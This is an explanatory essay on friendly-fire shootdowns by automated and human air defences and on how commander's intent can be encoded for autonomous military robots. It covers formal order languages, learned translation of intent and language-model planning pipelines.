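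Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but Hawley was less hopeful that it would work. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. The general who asked for the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

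Later events mostly support his doubts. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, along with a larger command team meant to give those in charge a better picture of the airspace. Friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. During the war, after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force had barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even to defend themselves. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. Permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but the restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

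### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea, 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the warships accompanying the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. On the night of 21 December the group carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who replied with drones and missiles. According to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the ships had already shot down two anti-ship missiles and two drones when the cruiser fired at American jets coming in to land.

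The first interceptor destroyed an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. Both crew members saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected in time. About a minute later, a second interceptor passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released its investigation a year later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the equipment faults. The ship's IFF intermittently displayed old data, left out replies in the newer encrypted mode, and failed to match replies to the tracks that the ships were sharing. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had been dropping out for weeks. The cruiser had reduced its main radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing.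 A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

Many of the crew knew that IFF was unreliable, but the sailors on watch that night did not know it had failed. This was probably worse than having no IFF, because a crew that believes its IFF is working will still treat a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites one account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. At that rate, a crew may come to see breakdowns as normal and stop reporting them.

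Air Force Times reported that observers on the cruiser also wrongly believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The system had tagged the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles. That would have been a sensible conclusion about something flying towards the carrier during an attack if every friendly aircraft had been back on deck.

The false belief began in the planning. *Gettysburg* had sailed with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shooting. Its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes, and the air wing's plan for defending the group did not reach every unit. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain. He had to work out which aircraft were still in the air from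 a plan that had since changed.

The last safeguard was an order to stop firing. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a legal officer with the group noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled as a missile. Then somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fighting, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired its second interceptor about a minute after the first, so only a very fast order could have prevented that shot. The delay still mattered because more jets were returning and the crew had already targeted a third. The War Zone adds that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear some calls to cease fire. People had evidently recognised the mistake but either lacked the authority to stop the firing or could not reach those who had it.

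How much the equipment contributed is harder to determine. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates challenging a superior's mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. But officials told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system since the incident.

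More than 30 American warships had fought in the region, and none of the others is known to have shot down its own jet in this way, so the fault alone was probably not enough to cause the shooting. But if many ships share a fault, it is likely to eventually occur on one of them on the same night as a confused plan and a badly integrated crew.

The investigators held the captain responsible. They found his decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he could have known, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. They also wrote that people at several levels could have prevented the incident. The admiral commanding US naval forces in Europe and Africa accepted part of the blame, saying he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

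### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

In the third case, on the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, gives little more detail and notes that the cause was under investigation.

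Press reports, based mainly on unnamed sources, suggest that Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground-fired missiles were no longer the leading theory. EurAsian Times quoted a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, one for each jet lost. These reports are consistent with the official statement, because "air defences" can include fighter aircraft. But CENTCOM declined to comment on the suspected role of Kuwaiti planes, and *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) called the claim about a single F/A-18 uncorroborated.

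Physical evidence partly supports the reports. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six people suggested hits from behind by a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead. Video appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both tail fins gone. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that specialists who studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. This evidence makes a fighter the most likely shooter, but it does not explain why anyone fired.

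Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them, or who gave permission to fire. The former pilot said that pilots normally query an aircraft first and, if no friendly code comes back, identify it by eye. He found the incident "perplexing" because an F-15E is hard to mistake for any Iranian aircraft. He also said that the lack of a friendly code would not justify shooting unless the aircraft showed hostile intent. If a fighter did fire, either someone skipped these steps or the pilot followed them and still reached the wrong conclusion.

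The defenders were under real pressure, as an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. The War Zone reported that Qatar shot down two Iranian strike aircraft heading for a large air base that same week, so a Kuwaiti pilot had good reason to expect enemy jets as well as drones. In June, three men presented as pilots on Iranian state television claimed that they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two low-flying F-5s and that the resulting confusion led to the shootdowns. Their faces were hidden and they had an obvious reason to boast, but a surprise raid would help explain a hurried decision.

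No final findings appear to be public nine months later. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated 5 October) still relies on CENTCOM's March statement. The report lists four F-15Es destroyed in the war, so friendly fire accounts for three of the four.

Later in the same war, on 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a preliminary finding that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is not yet clear whether a weapon hit the jet.

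### What the cases have in common

| | Iraq, 2003 | Red Sea, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jets lost | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Deaths | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| What the shooters thought they were firing at | An anti-radiation missile and a ballistic missile | Anti-ship missiles | Not public |
| IFF | Very poor, as in earlier exercises | Faulty, but the watch team thought it worked | Not public |
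| Data from other units | Little, over weak links | Unreliable for weeks | Not public |
| Who or what decided | Mostly software | The ship's captain | Probably one or more pilots |

In Iraq and the Red Sea, the shooters mistook friendly jets for missiles, not enemy aircraft. This mistake is especially dangerous because it weakens several safeguards at once. A missile leaves only seconds to decide. It never answers an IFF query, so the shooters see nothing suspicious when a jet doesn't reply. It also has nobody aboard, so shooting at it by mistake seems to waste only an interceptor. A system designed only to separate friendly aircraft from hostile ones would not catch the error.

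In all three places, real attacks made any given contact more likely to be hostile and overloaded the people and equipment that had to check it. Exercises rarely reproduce both effects. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The Kuwait reports, if true, also show the limits of the exposure calculation, which assumes that mistakes are independent. One pilot who wrongly decides that a formation is hostile may fire at every aircraft in it. The three losses would then have come from a single identification error, though three in one morning would have seemed almost impossible under that assumption.

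### What applies to machines that act alone

The exposure argument applies more strongly to autonomous systems because there may be so many of them. Ten thousand drones that each assess 50 contacts a day would make 500,000 assessments a day, and would pass the 2.46 million of the Patriot example within five days. The false belief aboard *Gettysburg* that all the jets had landed was confined to one ship, but a fault in software shared by many drones could affect every drone that met the same conditions. A correction can also reach every drone that is still in contact.

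A machine that relies on a broken IFF receiver will also make the same mistake as the cruiser's watch team, though it could be better at detecting the fault. The check described earlier for jamming, querying friendly units at known positions, would also expose a broken receiver. People tire of repeating such checks, particularly when the equipment fails several times a day, but a machine can keep running them if its designers include them.

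In the F/A-18 incident over Iraq, the order "Bring your launchers to ready" had an effect on batteries in automatic mode that the officer who gave it did not intend. A crew had the chance to notice this, but a machine with no crew would need a way to confirm what a change of setting will cause it to do before making the change.

An autonomous system has no operator to be bored, afraid, reluctant to contradict a captain or too trusting of automation. The person who may trust the machine too much is now the commander who decides where to send it. Poor training has a closer equivalent in a recognition program trained only on ordinary cases. Hawley observed that crews who had practised only routine drills were brittle in the same sense as the software they supervised.

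The usual remedies are harder to apply to autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board mainly recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, which is impossible when a machine has lost its link. Safe corridors and narrower tasks still work without a link because a commander can set them before the machine leaves, and the machine only has to recognise its own position.

These cases don't show that software makes more mistakes than people do. Investigators studied them because they went wrong, and nobody has counted how often crews or software correctly held fire. If the press reports about Kuwait are right, one pilot shot down more friendly jets in a morning than all the Patriot batteries did in a month. Iraq provides the best evidence on automated firing, but the software involved is now more than 20 years old, and a crew could in principle have stopped it from firing.

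The hardest safeguard to replace may be the radio call that *Gettysburg*'s targets made. Someone under friendly fire can usually tell human shooters to stop, even if they are slow to respond. The robot at the bridge has lost its radio link, so if it opened fire on the scouts, they would need another signal to stop it, such as a coded light or a spoken password. An enemy could learn to copy that signal, so the robot could stop firing but keep its weapon trained on the group until it had checked further. This would give saboteurs a few seconds, but it might save all six scouts.

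## What commander's intent is

A robot that never mistook a friend for an enemy could still spend all night guarding a bridge that nobody needed. It would need its commander's intent to know when to stop. Human subordinates still misread intent statements, even though armies have been writing them for decades.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression" of purpose and end state, a definition shared by all the American services. The Army also lets commanders add key tasks, which the shared definition does not mention.

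Suppose that a captain gives the job of guarding the bridge to a lieutenant with a platoon of 30 soldiers instead of to a robot. The column due to cross by dawn is carrying ammunition to a garrison that expects an attack at noon. The captain's intent could then have three parts:

- The purpose is the reason for the operation. The Army wants a broader reason than the one attached to the immediate task. The platoon holds the bridge so that the column can cross, but the broader purpose is to get ammunition to the garrison before noon.
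- Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, whichever unit does it. Here they are to keep a river crossing open and to keep the enemy off the road beyond it.
- The end state is the set of conditions that should exist when the operation is over. Here the column has reached the garrison with its load, the enemy is still north of the road, and the local villagers still have a bridge.

Many officers learned an older formula with "method" in place of key tasks. A method describes how the force will do the job, for example by passing the column over the bridge in three groups. This is easy to picture but useless if the column crosses somewhere else. In *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley, the Canadian defence researchers Bryant, Blais and Baranski report the objection that a method can obscure the goal and discourage subordinates from using initiative.

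In the same book, the Canadian colonel Bernd Horn includes the risk the commander will accept. This is useful because the lieutenant would otherwise have to guess whether to hold on if he were losing half his platoon. Horn also quotes NATO's definition of command, which Canada has adopted and which gives authority to an individual. The intent therefore belongs to one person, and the American and Australian manuals hold that person accountable for what subordinates do with the authority they receive.

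The Army thinks a statement of commander's intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because it wants junior leaders to be able to remember the intent without looking at the written order.

### When the column turns away

At 3 a.m. the lieutenant hears by radio that shelling has forced the column to head for a ford eight kilometres upstream. Jamming then cuts off the radio before the captain can give him new orders, but he still knows everything she told him the evening before.

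| | What the captain told him | Its use after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Hold the bridge until dawn | Keeps him at a crossing the column will not use |
| Plan | Two squads on the far bank and one on the near bank; the column crosses in three groups from 4 a.m. | None, because it covers only a crossing at the bridge |
| Constraint | Do not go beyond the railway on the far bank, where another unit is watching for the enemy | Rules out one route to the ford |
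| Rules of engagement | Fire only at people who attack or are about to | Apply wherever he goes |
| Intent | Get the ammunition to the garrison before noon | Gives him a reason to help at the ford |

A constraint and the rules of engagement limit what he may do, but only the intent gives him a goal. Even the intent does not settle whether he should leave. The Army gives subordinates two tests for acting on their own: whether the action will further the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation.

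Moving to the ford probably passes the test of intent, but the risk of disruption is harder to judge. Any friendly troops already at the ford will not be expecting a platoon to arrive in the dark, and may shoot at it. The captain may also still want the bridge, for the column's return or to keep the enemy watching the wrong crossing. The lieutenant could leave one squad behind and take the other two. He has to decide quickly, because the eight-kilometre walk takes about two hours.

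When orders no longer fit the situation, the Army expects a subordinate to ask his captain before departing from them, if he can reach the captain in time. If he can't, the Army requires him to depart from them. If he is unsure whether to ask first or seize a passing opportunity, he should act, as long as he stays within the commander's intent.

The captain's stated purpose can be too narrow or too broad to guide the lieutenant. If she had said only that the column needed to cross the bridge, he would know that his job had lapsed but not what to do next. If she had said that the aim was to win the war, he could have justified almost anything. The need for a purpose between these two is a good reason for the Army's practice of making each commander's intent fit within the intent of the commander two levels up.

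The Army's favourite cases are easier than the lieutenant's. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked nearby enemy positions, cut communication lines and blocked roads. The most exaggerated German reports gave ten times their true number. The paratroopers had been sent to shield a landing from the sea, and almost any attack on a German unit helped with that, whereas fewer of the lieutenant's options would serve the commander's intent.

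### Mission command

Mission command, the style of command that relies most on intent, comes from Prussia, whose army rethought its methods after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted commanders to state the objective and leave the tactical details to officers on the spot. The German army wrote this approach, known as *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations in 1888. But an Australian Army journal article, *‘Anything but simple and clear cut’ (Mission Command response)*, summarises the historian David Stahel's finding that the approach never had a "golden age". Prussian officers understood it in different ways, and some opposed it because they thought modern battles needed close coordination. Western armies adopted it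 after 1945 largely because it had supposedly given the Germans advantages in the Second World War. American regulations had instructed commanders as early as 1905 to stress the object and leave the means open, but the term "commander's intent" entered the US Army's main operations manual only in 1982. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) is more cautious and puts mission command at one end of a spectrum, with "prescriptive command", or detailed orders strictly followed, at the other.

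The Australians still prefer the mission command end of the range. Their list of its principles matches the American one but adds verification. The Americans also accept that control must sometimes be tight, and give river crossings as an example, because many units have to act in the right sequence. The two doctrines therefore differ mainly in emphasis. Under either, the captain could reasonably have given the lieutenant very little freedom while the column was on the bridge and much more once it had gone elsewhere.

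### What people add to the words

A commander's brief statement of intent leaves out most of what a subordinate needs to know. The Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide intent into explicit and implicit parts. Explicit intent is what people communicate openly, in orders and in discussing them. Implicit intent is the knowledge, expectations and beliefs they use to interpret what is communicated.

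Pigeau and McCann draw intent as a pyramid with the explicit part as its tip. Below it are three layers of implicit intent, each broader than the one above. All three would affect what the lieutenant does:

- The personal layer comes from individual experience. He has worked for the captain for a year and knows that she forgives a wrong decision more easily than a late one.
- The military layer comes from training and tradition. He would not leave the bridge open to the enemy without at least posting a lookout, although nobody told him to post one.
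- The cultural layer comes from the society he grew up in. It would not occur to him to make villagers walk ahead of his platoon to set off any mines.

A commander can give explicit intent in a ten-minute briefing, but people acquire implicit intent over years of education, training and working together. Some of it is written down. The Australian Defence Force tells commanders that on operations the mission generally comes before their people, and their people before equipment, whereas in training the mission generally comes last. An Australian lieutenant who has absorbed this does not need to hear it again at the bridge. An officer from an allied army might have learned different priorities and could interpret the captain's words differently, and a machine would have only the priorities its designers gave it.

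Bryant and his co-authors describe weaknesses in the theory in Stouffer and Farley's book. Nobody has shown that the layers differ in influence in the way the pyramid suggests, and the layers are hard to separate because an army's habits come partly from its country's culture. The argument can also become circular. Pigeau and McCann define command and control as establishing common intent to achieve coordinated action, so the claim that good command depends on common intent is nearly true by definition. To test it, researchers would have to measure common intent separately from performance. For now, the theory describes what written statements leave out better than it explains how much each layer matters.

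A commander can also state some of the implicit intent. Bryant and his co-authors describe proposals for a fuller statement that includes likely problems and signs that the plan is failing. The captain might have said that heavy shelling on the column's route would probably send it to the ford. The lieutenant could then have begun preparing to move when he heard the guns, before any message arrived.

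### A test with four battalions

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well intent gets through. They worked with four active US Army battalions, each with four company commanders serving under a battalion commander. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers gave each battalion commander an order from the next level up. With his staff, he wrote his own order, including a statement of intent.
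2. The company commanders wrote orders for their companies and briefed them back to him.
3. The researchers read all the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy blocked a company from completing its task, although it could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly easily and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commander said what he would expect each company commander to do. The company commanders, on video, thought aloud about what they would do.
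5. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether each response matched his intent.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two surprises, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses. Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those 17. In three, the company commander had stayed where he was because he misread the situation, which happened to be what his battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the response differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had given, but he had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

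| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any response the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without the three lucky matches | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without the three generous judgements | 11 | 34% |

The researchers' main figure is 34 percent. Removing the lucky matches makes sense, because a lucky match doesn't show that intent was communicated. Removing the generous judgements is more debatable, since a commander is presumably the best authority on what he meant. The researchers also don't report re-examining the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected, some of which may have been closer than they seemed. The middle figure is probably the fairest, but even by that measure, intent was not communicated more than half the time.

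These failures occurred under fairly good conditions. All the participants belonged to the same army, had a written statement that the researchers considered sufficient, and had briefed their plans back. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longest were not clearly better at matching. This is mild evidence against the importance of the personal layer, though 16 people are too few to rule it out.

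Nobody scored the results of the decisions, so the 34 percent does not mean that the other 66 percent were bad. A company commander might have thought of something better than his superior had. The researchers designed the surprises to make the plan useless, so the figure also does not measure how often subordinates go wrong in ordinary operations. With only 32 responses, the true rate under these conditions could be from about 20 to 50 percent, and even that range assumes independent responses, which these were not. Most importantly, no group worked without a statement of intent, so the experiment cannot show whether the statements helped.

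The recordings give some clues about why some company commanders failed to match their superior's intent. Those who succeeded began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They also referred to the intent statement and recognised that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. Some refused to act until they had more information, and others kept to their assigned task when an event elsewhere on the battlefield threatened the whole operation. One ordered a move that his company did not have time to complete, an error of tactical skill that a better-worded statement would not have prevented.

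Wording probably did contribute to other failures. Many statements contained a detailed method, which Shattuck and Woods compare to a single path through a problem. When something unexpected blocks that path, the subordinate needs to know which outcomes are acceptable so that he can find another way to reach one.

### Jargon and conversation

Captain Bill Shafley, who commanded a US Navy destroyer squadron, thinks many intent statements are barely usable. In *Put the Commander back in Commander’s Intent*, he complains that they are full of terms such as "end state", "critical information requirements" and "acceptable level of risk", which look neat on slides but give subordinate commanders little information. He blames the planning process, in which staff officers draft the statement from their own analysis. He wants commanders to write it themselves in plain language.

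He includes himself in the criticism. His staff spent a long exercise period refining the format of their orders, but he still had to summarise each one in plain words for the commanders under him. Junior officers also telephoned him in the middle of the night with information required by his own carefully written orders, but it turned out not to matter.

Shafley's model for commander's intent is a letter that Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote to his two carrier admirals before the Battle of Midway in 1942. In five sentences, Nimitz told them when to risk their ships, which Shafley sums up as avoiding an attack unless they knew they could win. The letter left the admirals to judge the odds of a carrier battle for themselves, which they were trained to do. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, it could be short because the admirals supplied so much implicit intent. Midway was a single battle, so the American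 victory there cannot show that short letters generally work better than long ones.

Standard terms are meant to save time and prevent misunderstanding, but they do not always work. In the experiment with the four battalions, some company commanders and their superiors disagreed about what tactical terms meant.

Conversation is the usual way to clarify intent, and the U.S. Army advises commanders to deliver theirs in person where possible so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. At one of the Army's training centres, a brigade commander had written a long statement describing what each of his units would do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, the brigade commander gave a shorter answer that was much easier to act on. He said that if the battalion failed at one particular job, another force would not be able to get through.

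A reply from the subordinate is just as useful. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Grant wrote to General Sherman, asking him to break up the Confederate army facing him. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent it within a week, and added that he would keep that army too busy to send troops against Grant. This showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign fitted into the overall plan.

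Without such replies, intent can lose detail as it passes down the chain. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Horn gave his Canadian battalion detailed orders on how to prepare, and thought he had made his intent clear. Months later he saw that one platoon commander had passed on only three lines: nobody knew what was happening, the soldiers should be ready to move, and they might go anywhere to do security tasks. Horn concluded that commanders have to keep discussing their intent at every level, and he warned that even face-to-face conversations can go wrong.

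The company commanders in the experiment had briefed their orders back and still often failed to match their superiors' intent. Briefing back tests whether subordinates understand the plan, but they need the intent mainly when the plan has failed. Shattuck and Woods therefore suggest that commanders check understanding by posing hypothetical situations.

In the bridge example, the captain could have asked the lieutenant beforehand what he would do if the column went somewhere else. If he had said he would stay where he was, she could have told him to leave one squad at the bridge and take the other two to the new crossing along the near bank, where friendly troops would be expecting him. This conversation would have taken about a minute, but by 3 a.m. it was too late to have it.

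## Translating intent into instructions a machine can follow

If the captain at the bridge had a robot instead of the lieutenant, telling it to keep the crossing open for the ammunition column would not be enough. Someone would have to turn that intent into places, times, limits and a test for when the job is over. People have usually done this. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the human team behind five large field experiments with robot swarms. The commander set objectives and planned the mission but did not command the swarm directly. A swarm operator used software to convert the plan into swarm tactics and recommended changes as circumstances developed.

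Engineers have been trying to automate that conversion for more than twenty years. *An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (Wood, Zaientz and colleagues, 2004) describes software meant to let company commanders direct robots in ordinary military language. The researchers observed that commanders often give people only the intent, and people add context or ask for more. Robots could not do this, so operators had to specify every detail. The software, tested with simulated robots, copied a commander's staff by dividing the work among programs that monitored events, coordinated units and assigned tasks.

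Designers now have three main options. An officer can write the order in a formal language, a program can learn from examples how to translate prose orders, or a general-purpose language model can both translate the order and plan the mission. Orders always leave something out, and the options differ mostly in who or what supplies the missing information.

### Orders as filled-in forms

Military orders are normally written in prose, which different readers can interpret differently. Battle Management Language, or BML, restricts orders to agreed terms in an agreed structure, with slots for who acts, what they do, where, when and why. The robot's task at the bridge might look like this:

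- Who: robot 1
- What: guard
- Where: the bridge
- When: from 9 p.m. until task 7 is complete
- Why: to make task 7 possible

Task 7 is the column's crossing. Because the "why" slot points to another task, software can work out that cancelling the crossing removes the reason for the guard. If the officer had typed "to help the column" instead, the software could have stored and displayed the words but drawn no conclusion from them.

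In 2006 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization began developing the Coalition Battle Management Language. It planned to agree on a shared data model, then a grammar, then an ontology (a machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they are related). Heffner and Gupton's *Implementing a Standards Development Framework for the Coalition Battle Management Language* describes the language as a way to exchange information among command, simulation and autonomous systems. The organisation published it as a standard in 2014 and has since replaced it with C2SIM, whose general standard and extension for land operations date from 2020.

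*C2SIM in nutshell*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that C2SIM specifies the "what" and not the "how". This means that the standard defines the information that systems exchange and leaves engineers to choose the network that carries it. Mission command uses almost the same phrase in a different sense. The C2SIM phrase has no bearing on how much freedom a robot has in carrying out an order.

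The ontology lets an officer write general rules. In the mission language of *ORTAC+* (2023), the map is a network of points joined by roads. An officer who wants to keep the VBCI, a large French infantry vehicle, off narrow roads can write `edge_avoid("width < 10", "VBCI")`. The software then finds the roads and vehicles concerned, so the officer does not have to list them one by one. However, the rule may miss a narrow track if the map does not record its width.

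Another rule, `node_goal(14, "UGV")`, replaces a longer one that named two ground robots. The paper says this means "a UGV" should be at point 14 when the mission ends. An officer would need to know whether one robot is enough or both must get there. The designers of a formal language choose a single answer to such questions, but the officer may assume a different one.

*Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) presents an ontology for teams of people and machines. It is meant to give both sides the same definitions, so that a person can direct a swarm and the swarm can report back in the same terms. Its example is shepherding, in which one or more machines steer a larger group as a sheepdog steers a flock.

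Any such ontology has to separate tasks, roles, effects and constraints, which people run together in ordinary speech. Guarding is a task. A role assigns a machine to a task for a time, so the same robot can be a guard tonight and a scout tomorrow. An effect is a state of the world, such as a bridge that friendly trucks can cross, regardless of who brings it about. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. The difference between a task and an effect is especially important for intent. If another unit secures the bridge, a robot whose goal is the effect can move on to more useful work, while one given only the task will keep guarding.

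An order written in a formal language has the same meaning for every machine that uses the standard correctly, and software can check a plan against that order. But the order leaves out whatever the officer did not write down or had no term for. If the captain remarks that the bridge matters "for now", a lieutenant will expect her to change her mind, but the form above has no place for the remark.

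### Encoding the bridge

A fuller encoding of the captain's order could have these parts:

| Part | What the captain wants | What the robot stores |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The column can cross safely | No hostile person or vehicle within 200 metres of the bridge |
| Constraint | Keep clear of the unit watching the railway | Never go beyond the railway |
| Constraint | Fire only in response to an attack or an imminent one | Keep the weapon locked unless a hostile contact is attacking or about to |
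| Priorities | Protect the trucks first, then the bridge, then the robot | Choose the plan with the lowest expected truck losses; break ties by damage to the bridge, then to the robot |
| Stopping condition | Return once the column is across | Return when 20 trucks have crossed |

Suppose two of the 20 trucks break down on the way. Their crews load the ammunition onto the other 18, which all cross safely before dawn. The count stops at 18, so the robot stays at the bridge, and jamming prevents the captain from calling it back.

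The intent was encoded as if every truck that set out would arrive. The captain never mentioned that some might not, because any lieutenant would ask the last driver whether anyone was still behind, and would not keep a platoon at the bridge for two trucks he knew had been abandoned.

Other stopping conditions replace this assumption with new ones. If the robot leaves when no truck has crossed for 30 minutes, a 40-minute halt under shelling could make it leave while half the column is still waiting to cross. It could instead leave at a fixed time, but the column may be late, or wait for a signal from the last truck, which may not get through. The most faithful condition would be to stop when guarding the bridge no longer helps to get ammunition across. The robot cannot observe that directly, so it would have to estimate where the remaining trucks were and what their crews were likely to do.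 An instruction closer to the captain's meaning therefore also requires more judgement from the machine.

The priorities have a different fault. Because the robot compares damage to the bridge only when truck losses are equal, it would let the bridge be destroyed to reduce expected losses by a hundredth of a truck. The captain wanted the villagers to keep their bridge and would never make that trade. She could instead use weights, such as 100 points for a truck, 300 for the bridge and 10 for the robot. A hundredth of a truck would then be worth one point, too little to justify losing the bridge, but she would have to decide beforehand that the bridge was worth exactly three trucks.

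### Learning to translate from examples

A program that extracts goals and constraints from ordinary prose could spare officers from writing code in combat. In *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) trained such a program using the board game Risk, in which players deploy troops on a map and fight for territory. They treated the goals and constraints as a formal version of commander's intent.

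Participants saw a map on which two opponents had already deployed troops, and placed 14 of their own. They then scored six goals from −100 to 100. A score of 100 for "maximize battles" meant fighting as often as possible, and −100 as rarely as possible. They also chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a particular continent, and described their strategy in at least 200 characters. The 230 participants produced 1,053 examples, with descriptions averaging 99 words.

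The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model that had already learned general English, on these examples. The model used the description and the troop placements to put each goal into one of five bands and pick constraints from a list of 190. The researchers tested it on 30 examples kept out of the training data, and gave the same examples to 114 people recruited online and to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

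| Interpreter | Goals right, of 6 | Constraints right, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 (46%) | 5.53 (69%) |
| People | 1.87 (31%) | 4.28 (54%) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 (35%) | 3.80 (48%) |

The trained model was significantly better than the people and ChatGPT on both measures, but its scores were still low. If its errors were independent, it would get all six goals right for only about one description in 100. Some of the errors may have been minor, because a goal placed in the neighbouring band counted as wrong, and the researchers suspected that participants used the scale differently. The constraint scores may overstate performance, because an example in the paper counts a slot correctly left empty as a correct answer.

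The comparison with people was also limited, because they had only a short tutorial and one worked example, whereas the model had learned from about 1,000 examples how players of this kind used words and numbers. A staff officer who had worked with a commander for a year would have been a stronger competitor. ChatGPT also had only one worked example, and it ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do.

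Participants chose their goals and constraints from lists before describing their strategy, so the descriptions probably echoed the wording of the lists more than a spontaneous order would. The model could also use the troop placements, which showed what the player had already done, information that a robot waiting for orders would not have. This advantage was small: removing the placements lowered the model's scores by about three percentage points on constraints and one on goals. Tambwekar and colleagues did not have a program play the game with the extracted goals, so nobody knows how much the errors would have mattered.

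Learned translation lets a commander speak freely, but it loses anything that is not on its lists. If none of the 190 constraints covers bluffing, the program cannot pass on a player's plan to bluff, however clearly he explains it. The commander may still believe that the machine received the whole message, whereas an officer using a formal language would at least notice that it had no term for bluffing.

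### From plain words to a plan

A general-purpose language model needs no fixed list, because it can write goals and constraints of its own. Suppose that the captain says, "Keep the bridge open for the column, but stay this side of the railway." A system built around such a model could handle the order in four steps:

1. The language model rewrites the order as goals, constraints, priorities and a stopping condition.
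2. The same model, or a separate planning program, turns these into actions, such as driving to the near end of the bridge and watching the far bank.
3. Conventional software checks the plan against the map, the robot's battery and the constraints, and rejects any route across the railway.
4. The robot's control software carries out the plan and asks for a new one if something blocks it.

The checks in the third step compare the plan with the structured version of the order, not with what the captain meant. Suppose the model misreads 50 out of 1,000 orders, and reads the other 950 correctly but breaks a constraint in 100 of the resulting plans. If the checks catch 99 of those 100, 51 bad plans remain, and 50 of them come from misreadings. Even perfect checks would catch only one more.

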